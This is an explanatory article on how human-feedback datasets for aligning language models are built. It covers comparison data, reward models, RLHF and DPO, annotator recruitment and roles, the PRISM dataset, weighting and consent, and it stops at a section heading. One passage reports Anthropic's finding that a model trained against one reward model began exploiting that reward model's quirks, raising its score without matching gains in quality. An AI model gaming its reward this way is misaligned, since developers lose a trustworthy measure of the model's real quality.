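# Building human-feedback datasets for aligning language models responsibly

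## How human judgements train a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. At this stage the model holds a great deal of information but answers questions poorly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at this stage, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then went on to produce text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

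Post-training, the further training a language model receives after its initial training, depends partly on data that people make for the purpose. An annotator is anyone, paid or not, who writes, compares, rates or corrects text for such a dataset. Annotators' judgements shape the length and tone of the finished model's answers and which requests it refuses.

### The kinds of human data

In an invented example, the prompt is "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of a carpet stain that was there when I moved in. What can I do?" An annotator sees two candidate responses, which are model answers to be judged. Response A advises the tenant to find dated photographs and the move-in inventory, and adds that the procedure depends on the country. Response B gives the same advice about evidence, but doesn't mention that the procedure varies by country and promises that the tenant will win in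 court.

| Form | What the annotator supplies |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A full answer: "Start with the inventory you signed when you moved in, and look for dated photographs of the carpet..." |
| Comparison | A is better than B |
| Rating | A: 4 out of 5. B: 2 out of 5 |
| Written explanation | "B promises a win in court. Nobody can know that from two sentences." |
| Rubric | Tells the tenant to gather dated evidence (+5). Says that the procedure depends on the country (+3). Promises that the tenant will win (−2) |

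Training on demonstrations teaches the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each token in the annotator's answer. Demonstrations are slow to write. Most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can produce one, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, gives this as a main reason why comparisons work so well. But a comparison records only which answer the annotator preferred, and both answers may be wrong.

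People find it hard to rate a complex answer with a single number, according to *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues. Scores vary from person to person and may not separate answers of similar quality, although they appear to carry more information than rankings. Neither a score nor a ranking shows a developer what was wrong with an answer.

A written explanation needs an extra step before a model can train on it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model receives its first answer and an annotator's criticism of it, then writes several revisions. The developers use a scoring function to pick the revision that best follows the criticism, then train the model on it. At the time, only large models could revise their answers this way. When asked to remove offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model succeeded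 38.5 per cent of the time and the smallest 1 per cent.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for marking responses to a given task. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) express the mark as a weighted sum, which is the total of the response's score on each criterion multiplied by that criterion's weight. If the score is 1 when a criterion applies and 0 when it does not, A earns 5 + 3 = 8 and B earns 5 − 2 = 3.

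Dataset makers often convert one form of judgement into another, for example by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one to make a comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. When they shuffled all the comparisons together, their model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because comparisons from one ranking largely repeat each other. A preference dataset (a collection of comparisons or ratings of model responses) can therefore contain fewer independent judgements than comparisons.

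### From one comparison to a changed model

Before a training program can use the record "A beat B", it needs a quantity to push up or down. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that gives each response a hidden score, its reward r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A has a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.2. The gap is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so we would expect annotators to choose A about 69 times in 100. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 5.0 and 4.2 would give the same probability as 1.0 and 0.2, and a reward on its own does not show that an answer is good.

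Developers cannot observe these rewards directly, so they estimate them with a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. They train it to give high probability to the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. The correction to the reward gap is also more than twice as strong if the annotator chose B (0.69 against 0.31). Labels that the reward model rated as unlikely therefore affect training the most, even if the annotator clicked them by mistake.

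The formula also gives each response a single reward, with no separate rewards for individual annotators. The fitted gap is therefore 0.8 whether everyone leans mildly towards A or 69 people in 100 always want A and the other 31 always want B.

Next comes reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is:

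average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

The drift is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets how strongly training penalises it. Without this penalty, the language model starts to produce kinds of text that annotators never judged, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested both the reward model and the training that relies on it. On held-out comparisons, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data predicted annotators' choices about as often as the formula implies, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. They then split their data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and trained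 a language model against the first while scoring it with the second. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first scored the language model higher than the second did, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks of the first reward model and that its score was rising faster than its quality.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter route from the same comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the model that maximises the objective above gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

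r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for A and B, so it cancels out of r_A − r_B. This leaves the Bradley-Terry formula, with the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, most strongly when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.8 means that the odds of A over B have grown about 3,000-fold since training began. Small shifts in each token's probability are enough to produce this change in a long answer, because the answer's probability is a product over hundreds of tokens.

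In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. However, standard DPO learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. A poor choice of candidate responses therefore probably does more damage with DPO.

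### The first datasets, 2022 to 2023

Newer models have long overtaken the ones described here. In 2022 OpenAI built InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. Ouyang and colleagues used roughly 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, the last without human labels. Annotators preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data followed within weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn, mostly using their own sense of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and early in the project about twenty people had supplied about 80 per cent of the data. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers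 only about 63 per cent of the time. Other researchers have since audited the dataset.

Both companies paid their annotators, whereas OpenAssistant Conversations relied on more than 13,500 volunteers, who knew that their contributions would become public. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that the dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers earned points on a leaderboard for writing prompts, playing the assistant, labelling each other's messages and ranking competing replies. They were not a representative group. 89.1 per cent identified as male, the median age was 26, and a small number of very active users wrote much of the data. The gender and age figures appear to rest on 270 answers to a survey, for which the organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server.

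Reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a chat ranking from 979 to 1068 but lowered its score on a programming test from 0.20 to 0.15. Köpf and colleagues suspect in particular that these mixed results arose because their volunteers ranked replies that people had written, while OpenAI's annotators ranked the output of the model in training. They had not yet tested that explanation.

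### What human data is for in 2026

People now supply a smaller share of the labels but a larger share of the hard cases. Lambert, in the edition of 29 November 2026, writes that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The shift is less clear for comparisons. Academic studies find that AI feedback, meaning labels produced by a language model, performs about as well as human labels, yet leading developers still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage, and how they mix the two is not public. People also write prompts, set difficult tasks and establish the correct answers that everyone tests against.

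Cost explains much of the change. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but biased. The claim about human data needs qualification, because his own chapter on preference data lists biases that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers and flattery.

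The best-known early example of AI feedback is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used feedback from a model for harmlessness, guided by a short list of written principles. The model criticised and revised its own answers using those principles, then chose between pairs of answers to create comparisons.

A rubric applies the same idea to a single prompt. Shan and Shao treat it as the same kind of object as a constitution, which applies to every input. Developers adopted rubrics because reinforcement learning had worked well on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, and they wanted something similar for tasks where no program can.

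A comparison judges only two responses, but a rubric can be used to mark every response a model gives to the prompt it was written for. In one small experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, about 3,000 in all, and had a language model do the marking. Training ran for 50 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step, and marking these roughly 12,800 answers cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The same judging model produced both this score and the training reward, so the rise alone does not show that people would like the answers better.

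Language models also write many of the rubrics, sometimes from an expert's reference answer. In such pipelines, human judgement now comes at an earlier stage and from fewer people. Their wording has more influence, because an ambiguous criterion misdirects the marking of every answer it is used to assess.

### Three duties

A dataset is responsible if its makers meet their separate duties to the people who supply the data, the people the trained model will affect, and the people who reuse the dataset.

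The people who supply data for a language model include more than its annotators. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also include workers who probe models for harmful output, often with long exposure to disturbing material, and people whose online writing ends up in training data without their knowledge. Users who write prompts supply data too. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, whom OpenAI told through a recurring notice that it might train on their data. Developers owe all these people honest information and protection from harm and exposure, and they owe fair pay to those who work for them.

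Language models affect many people who never use them. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a patient whose doctor takes notes with one. Such people have a claim to a model that does not simply reproduce the preferences of whoever happened to label the data. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its annotators, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, of the researchers who wrote the annotators' instructions, and of customers from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right one, and they thought it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once.

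People who reuse a dataset usually cannot ask its makers questions, but they need to know who made the data, how and for what purpose. A data statement, a structured document that accompanies the dataset, provides this information. Köpf and colleagues helped such users by publishing the lopsided demographics of their volunteers and advising that people use their models only for academic research.

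These duties can conflict. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests protects the public, but to do this Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and read them. The company warned them and often invited them to switch to the other task. A small team makes it easier to answer annotators' questions, as OpenAI found with its 40 contractors, but it leaves out most of the people the model affects. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to annotators from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. This requires a record of who belongs to the group. Anyone reusing the dataset would want that record to check the weighting, but in a team of 40 it could be enough to identify someone.

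## Deciding whose judgement counts and recruiting the annotators

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. Anthropic did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement, and favoured people who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations. Either policy can be right, depending on what the annotators are hired to do. Filtering by agreement makes sense when they must apply the researchers' views to thousands of new cases, but it can exclude people who might be very good at telling the researchers what they have missed.

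In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) discusses both projects and argues that developers rarely make clear what they want annotators' judgements for. That purpose affects whom they should recruit, what they should ask, how they should check the work and how they should handle disagreement between annotators.

### Three roles

Coyne describes three roles for annotators. In *extension*, annotators apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they can overrule the annotator, because their own view is the target. In *evidence*, annotators know something about the facts or about a community's views that the designers do not, so a disagreement gives the designers a reason to change their minds. In *authority*, annotators decide on behalf of the public, and their decision counts because of who they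 are, even if the designers would have decided otherwise. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably also designers who have agreed to be bound by the group's decisions.

Suppose a user asks for a diet to lose ten kilograms in a month. The model suggests eating 1,200 calories a day and advises the user to see a doctor first. Is the reply harmful? The table follows Coyne's recommendations for each role, with questions invented for this case.

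| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Does this reply break our policy on health advice?" | Against the designers' own labels, or by agreement between annotators | One yes-or-no label |
| Evidence about a fact | Dietitians and doctors | "From what you know, would this plan injure someone who followed it?" | By agreement between annotators | Usually one yes-or-no label |
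| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people here consider this reply harmful?" | Neither agreement nor designers' labels is a fair test | The share who say yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the model be barred from giving this reply?" | Neither agreement nor designers' labels is a fair test | Majority vote is a starting point, but fairness may require another rule |

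Suppose that 100 annotators answer and 30 of them say yes. If the annotators are extending the designers' policy, the 30 may well have misread it, and the designers can explain it again or dismiss them. If they are dietitians judging a fact, the majority is probably right, as long as they judged independently and each of them is right more often than not. If they are a sample of the community, nobody has made a mistake, and the result is that 30 per cent expect most people to object. A plain label of "harmless" omits that figure. If they have the authority to decide, the vote of 70 to 30 permits the model to give the reply. But the 30 may include most of the annotators who have had an eating disorder, and whether their votes should count for more is a moral question, which is why Coyne leaves the voting rule open.

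The same group shows how a diverse pool differs from a representative one. Someone who has had an eating disorder may see a danger in the plan that nobody else notices, so it makes sense to recruit more such people than their share of the population when gathering evidence about harm. If the annotators are voting on what the model may do, however, this gives the group more than its share of the votes, which needs a separate justification.

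Project teams often mix the roles without noticing. OpenAI's tests for InstructGPT applicants are an example. OpenAI marked applicants down if they agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time, compared their rankings of answers with the researchers' rankings, and graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. These tests suit extension, but OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups. The researchers might lack that knowledge, and an applicant who used it to contradict the researchers' labels would have lost marks on the agreement test. Coyne treats this as a minor case of a project defeating its own purpose.

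Some combinations work. If designers want annotators to track a fact or a community's view, they should recruit people who are good at that and stop comparing the annotators' judgements with their own. Authority and evidence can also be combined. For example, people accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get things right and because of how courts select them. Authority and extension cannot be combined, because removing people who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that the group's authority depends on.

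Coyne chooses the annotators' role by asking what would settle the question. Medical facts settle whether a dose is correct, so annotators with medical knowledge should supply evidence. A community's standards settle whether a word is offensive. Little settles whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, so the company can reasonably choose. Coyne favours authority for questions that affect the public and on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. A more general argument for extension is that it keeps the responsibility for harm with the developer.

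"Harmful" covers several of these questions at once, so Coyne recommends collecting separate data for each kind of judgement. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how much each kind counts when they conflict. The test also depends on how the designers sort the questions before any annotator sees a prompt. Designers who believe that ethics has correct answers, and that some people are better at finding them, will send a question about euthanasia to careful reasoners, while designers who doubt this will send it to a representative panel.

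### When the designers still write the rules

The most obvious difficulty with the authority role is that it is hard to see how annotators can have authority over the designers who hired them. The designers pick the values, write the questions, pay the annotators and decide how to combine the answers.

Coyne replies that organisations do this all the time. A government can create an independent agency, write its terms of reference and then let it make decisions that the government dislikes. Designers can likewise set up an annotation process and not interfere once it starts. The comparison shows that the authority role is possible. It also suggests a test for whether a project has achieved it, since an agency is independent only if the government does not reverse its decisions. A developer that claims to let the public decide should be able to show that it committed, before the results came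 in, to training on them whatever they were, because without that commitment the annotators are closer to advisers.

Annotators can also be free to define a quality without having any say in whether it is measured. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes choosing which qualities to measure from choosing who defines them. Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "harmful" meant, but had already chosen harmlessness as one of the qualities to measure. The public can help choose these qualities too. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 US adults proposed and voted on rules for a language model. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) reports that they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The result was a constitution of 75 clauses.

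The distinction matters most when something goes wrong, because a developer that advertises public input while quietly keeping a veto can blame the public for its own decision. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

### Where annotators come from

Every participant interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said that choosing the annotators was by far the biggest decision in managing them. The usual candidates are crowdworkers, trained contractors, survey panels, volunteers and experts with credentials, and projects often combine them.

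Crowdwork platforms are quick and cheap. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited workers through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and paid them $12 an hour, 1.6 times the US federal minimum wage. Workers had to be in the United States or United Kingdom, speak English as a first language, have attended college and have an approval rating of at least 95 per cent from earlier jobs. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers needed a 90 per cent approval rate and at least 500 accepted tasks, and had to pass an English test that resembled the real work. These platforms miss people who are rarely online. Filters like these also exclude beginners and, in the Prolific study, people who had not attended college.

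Contractors cost more and get more training. *SCRum-9* (2025), a dataset about rumours on social media, recruited native speakers of each language through universities and research institutes. It gave them a 40-minute online session and 60 test items that three researchers had already labelled, then kept the people whose labels closely matched the researchers'. It paid $20 an hour in gift vouchers, and annotation cost about $8,150 in total. Larger projects usually go through a data-labelling company. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that such a company set rates for the Community Alignment dataset, which had 3,603 annotators in five countries, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. A small trained team includes only people whom the recruiting network or company can reach.

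Survey panels are the natural choice when annotators are supposed to represent a population. The provider fills quotas for traits such as age and gender until the sample resembles the census. However, it can match only the traits it has quotas for, and it can recruit only from people who signed up to answer surveys.

Volunteers work without pay, so the main costs are organising them and checking their work. Because they care about the project, they may put in more time and effort than paid workers, as *EVENT5Ws* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Their interest in the project also determines who volunteers, and 89 per cent of OpenAssistant's volunteers were male. *EVENT5Ws* used university students, recruited through courses, mailing lists and student associations. Students are not necessarily more experienced than crowdworkers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*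 (2026) compared the two on two labelling tasks, with 15 people in each group. Before the first task, 9 students and 6 crowdworkers had never annotated. For the second, the numbers were 8 and 4.

Experts suit questions of fact, but their expertise has to match the question. The three "expert annotators" in the Mechanical Turk project were postgraduates in natural language processing, paid $30 an hour plus bonuses to check the parts of an automated evaluation system. They suited that job but would have been a strange choice for judging the diet plan. Experts are also scarce, and doctors' judgements are poor evidence of what patients find offensive or frightening.

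These hourly rates don't show what a useful judgement costs, because they come from different years, countries and tasks, and leave out platform fees and the time researchers spend training annotators and checking their work.

### Screening also selects opinions

A screening test can remove people with unusual views along with careless ones. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested applicants on four quotations that earlier annotators had labelled with very high agreement. This works well for recognising whether a quotation mentions family and friends, but a similar test for judging harm would favour people who share the common view. Approval ratings have a related weakness because they record whether previous clients were satisfied.

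People often answer survey questions without holding a settled opinion, and their answers depend on wording and context. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that this inconsistency leaned in a particular direction in two preference datasets, so it did not average out. Screening out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

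Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that much current practice treats noise as people's values. That is a strong argument for removing inconsistent annotators if the aim is to measure a fact or apply a policy. The argument is weaker if the annotators represent the public, because the public includes people with unsettled opinions, and removing them changes the result of the vote. The figure of 18.6 per cent also does not show which set of verdicts was better. A dataset's makers can at least run the analysis with and without the inconsistent annotators and publish the difference.

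Outsiders usually cannot check any of this. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that Google's first Gemini report mentioned considering gender presentation, age, and racial and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". The report did not make clear whether these included the preference data, and it gave no specifics on how Google screened or trained its annotators. The categories in *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of research papers published from 2018 to 2025, would be a reasonable minimum for disclosure: where the annotators came from, how crowdworkers were screened, whether annotators were trained, and whether they had relevant expertise.

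### PRISM

Few public preference datasets besides PRISM record enough about their annotators to show how choosing different people would have changed the results. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and described it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Newer models have replaced the 21 in the dataset, but its findings about annotator samples are still useful.

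The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. Of these, 1,396 then talked to the models. The instructions asked for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the participant and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. Nobody told them what a good answer was. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, and Kirk and colleagues put the cost of recruitment at about £14,850.

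Kirk and colleagues recruited all their participants from Prolific and required them to be fluent in English. About 68 per cent of the platform's fluent English speakers lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa. Opening the study to everyone would have produced a sample that reflected this membership, so the researchers ran 33 separate recruitment studies, nearly all for a single country, and limited the places in each. The US and UK studies used samples that Prolific matches to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ended up with 386 and 341 people. Of the other 31 studies, 25 balanced the numbers of men and women.

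The result was broader than the early datasets, as Kirk and colleagues' comparison shows:

| | Anthropic's main crowdworkers | InstructGPT contractors | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who gave their details | 28 | 19 | 1,500 |
| Under 35 | 46% | 74% | 50% |
| 55 or older | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| No university degree | 18% | 11% | 41% |
| Living in the United States | 100% | 17% | 26% |

The sample was still far from representative of the world's population. Almost half of the participants were recruited through the US and UK studies, 65 per cent were White, and 99 per cent of the text was in English. Only 60 people were born in Asia, and Israel accounted for 94 per cent of the participants in the "Middle East" category.

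Even the samples recruited to match the census did not match it. Prolific balances each trait separately, so a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of Asian people but too few Asian women. If a group's places take too long to fill, Prolific gives them to other groups, which mostly affects people over 65. Two cyberattacks on the study's website made the mismatch worse, because Prolific replaced people who were interrupted and later came back. Kirk and colleagues then selected smaller samples that were closer to the census, with 230 people for the US and 243 for the UK, but some groups were still off by about 7 percentage points. For example, they could not add Asian women aged 45 to 54 because there were none in the data.

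### How the choice of people changes the result

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM for three case studies. In the first, they examined whether different people talk to models about different things. They used a program to sort 70 per cent of the opening messages into 22 topics, then a regression to estimate how each participant's background affected the chance of choosing a topic, allowing for the type of conversation. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. Of all the estimated effects, 11 per cent passed a statistical test that about 1 per cent would pass by chance.

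Background therefore matters, but it only weakly predicts what a given person will say. Every topic attracted a mixture of people, and most clusters of very similar messages came from people at least as diverse as a random selection. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked the same thing still disagreed about the answers they got.

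The second case study used the ratings to rank the models. A model's score is the share of time a hypothetical person would spend on it if they kept switching between models, moving more often towards those that win head-to-head comparisons. Kirk and colleagues used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, a sample that gave the three types of conversation equal weight, and then recalculated the ranking for parts of the sample.

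The models' rankings varied a lot by participants' region. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places from its overall rank. One of Meta's small Llama models fell seven places in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by subject. The open model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

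These regional differences may be due to chance. In the same case study, when Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole sample, almost any of the top ten models could come first. The Asian group had at most 60 people, so a model's fall of seven places there may reflect regional taste or just who happened to take part. A developer that compares several good models with 100 annotators faces the same problem, even if it chooses the annotators perfectly.

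The third case study is the most direct test of whose judgement counts. Kirk and colleagues drew panels at random, took the model that each panel rated highest on average and measured how well that model suited various groups. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 and over. The researchers measured each group's average rating of the chosen model and how often the group's members picked that model when they saw it.

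Small panels more often chose a model that suited people less well. In the US data, all-male panels also did worse than mixed panels of the same size, in the sense that the mixed panels were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction.

The all-White panels appeared to do better than representative panels of 100 on the average rating across the whole US sample, but they did worse for participants who were not White. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-White panel and missed this difference. Developers therefore need to break results down by group even when the average looks good. No panel could have satisfied everyone, because even the most popular model won only 45 per cent of the time when people saw it alongside up to three others.

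The UK results were similar. But these panels chose among finished models. Kirk and colleagues did not train a new model on each panel's ratings, which they say was beyond the scope of their work. The panels also came from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction they were meant to predict, and the typical participant had rated only 14 of the 21 models. Groups may have wanted different answers to the same questions or just asked about different things, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. It does show that the choice of panel can change which model wins and who benefits.

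PRISM gave its participants unusual freedom to choose what to discuss and how to judge it, but in Coyne's terms this fell short of authority. PRISM describes the participation as "thin" because the researchers had no power to make any company change its model in response.

### Weights and quotas

If a sample comes out lopsided, its makers can give some people's judgements more weight. Suppose that a population is split evenly between two groups, but 700 of 1,000 annotators belong to the first group and 300 to the second. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

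first group: 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71

second group: 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67

Suppose 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second prefer response A to response B. A wins the unweighted count with 420 + 90 = 510 votes out of 1,000, but it gets 45 per cent of the weighted vote and loses. In training, each person's weight multiplies the penalty for their comparisons, so the model learns more from each member of the smaller group.

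Weighting has a price in precision, because the result now leans on fewer people. The standard measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (700 × 0.71² + 300 × 1.67²) ≈ 840

The weighted result is about as precise as one from 840 equally weighted people, if opinions vary about as much in both groups. Losing the equivalent of 160 people in precision is usually acceptable. With a split of 950 to 50, the weights are 0.53 and 10, and the effective sample is only about 190. One careless person in the small group counts for as much as 19 in the large one. At that point it is better to recruit more people.

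Weighting also cannot add opinions that nobody in the sample holds. If the 300 people in the smaller group are all young graduates, weighting gives young graduates' opinions more influence but still leaves out the rest of the group. The calculation also assumes that all annotators contribute the same number of judgements, which they rarely do. If one person supplies 500 comparisons and another supplies 5, each of the first person's judgements must be divided by 500 and each of the second's by 5 for the group weights to work as intended.

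A different approach is to pick a balanced panel and use only its judgements. Sana and colleagues did this with PRISM, using the lottery method that citizens' assemblies use to choose members. Their program drew 145 people to match US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. No larger panel could meet the quotas, even with some tolerance. They trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO on the panel's comparisons alone. In another version, they kept all 1,394 people and weighted each by their chance of being selected for the panel.

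They compared the models using the constitution that the 1,000 US adults had written. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 clauses and ranked the models' answers five times. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on the panel's comparisons beat the one trained on everybody's unweighted comparisons 61.8 per cent of the time, although it had learned from only a tenth as many comparisons. The weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0 per cent of the time. The order was the same at all three model sizes.

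This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that representativeness caused the improvement. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over many lotteries, training on a panel has the same objective as training with the weights. If balance explained the gain, the weighted model should have done about as well as the panel's. They drew only one panel for the main comparison, so its 145 members may have suited the test by luck. They did rule out the possibility that the panel's model won because it had changed more during training, since it still came first with fewer training steps. The weights also stopped people with many comparisons from dominating, which could account for some or all of the weighted model's four-point lead over the baseline (52.0 per cent against 48.0). Only 56 of the 145 panel members had taken part through the US study, so most of this "American" panel matched Americans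 demographically but lived elsewhere. The judge was also a language model, which may have its own biases.

Seven traits are a rough stand-in for what people value, so a panel can match all of them and still leave out an important point of view. Sana and colleagues do not claim that quotas make a dataset democratic. Quotas and weights also depend on sensitive records of people's traits. In PRISM, these records link a person's age, religion, ethnicity and country to what they told a chatbot about abortion, immigration or trouble at work.

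## Consent, privacy and working conditions

PRISM's participants gave those details after reading a consent form, and a university ethics committee had approved the study. Many commercial annotators get a contract and a confidentiality agreement instead, and some never learn whose model they are training.

Informed consent, a standard from medical and social research, requires that people receive the facts that matter to their decision, understand them and are free to refuse. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, sets a similar test for organisations that rely on consent to use personal data. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Some companies that hire annotators rely on other grounds that the law allows for using personal data.

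### What an annotator needs to know

A useful notice covers the purpose of the data, the client, who will receive it, the risks of the work and how to withdraw. The wording determines whether an annotator can act on it, as these invented examples show:

| | Too vague to help | Specific enough to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Your work helps to improve AI." | "Your comparisons will train a chatbot that answers questions about housing and debt." |
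| Client | "Our client" | "The chatbot belongs to Company X. We will ask you again before we give your work to anyone else." |
| Release | "We may share data with partners." | "We will publish your choices and explanations with your country and age group. Anyone can copy them." |
| Risks | "Some content may be sensitive." | "About one prompt in twenty describes violence or self-harm. You can skip these and we will still pay you." |
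| Withdrawal | "You may withdraw at any time." | "You can delete your work until 1 March. After that we can leave it out of new versions, but we cannot remove its effect on models we have already trained." |

Someone who is glad to improve a housing chatbot might refuse to help automate their own profession. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, 36 per cent believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, which suggests that this worry is common. The client's name also matters for conflicts of interest, since a lawyer who trains models in the evenings may spend the day representing someone who is suing the developer.

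Clients have reason to stay anonymous, since competitors could learn from a list of projects what a developer is working on, and annotators who know the client might judge its answers more kindly or more harshly than a rival's. That bias can only arise during annotation, so a project can borrow a method from psychology experiments and name the client afterwards, while annotators can still withdraw their work. If the name is a trade secret, the company can at least describe the product and let annotators rule out kinds of client in advance, such as armed forces. Both options are weaker forms of consent than naming the client at the start.

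Researchers should tell annotators how often they are likely to see disturbing prompts, because seeing one a week is a different job from seeing one every ten minutes. They should also explain in plain language how the data will be released, since a published record of someone's traits and writing may identify them even without a name.

### Withdrawing after a model is trained

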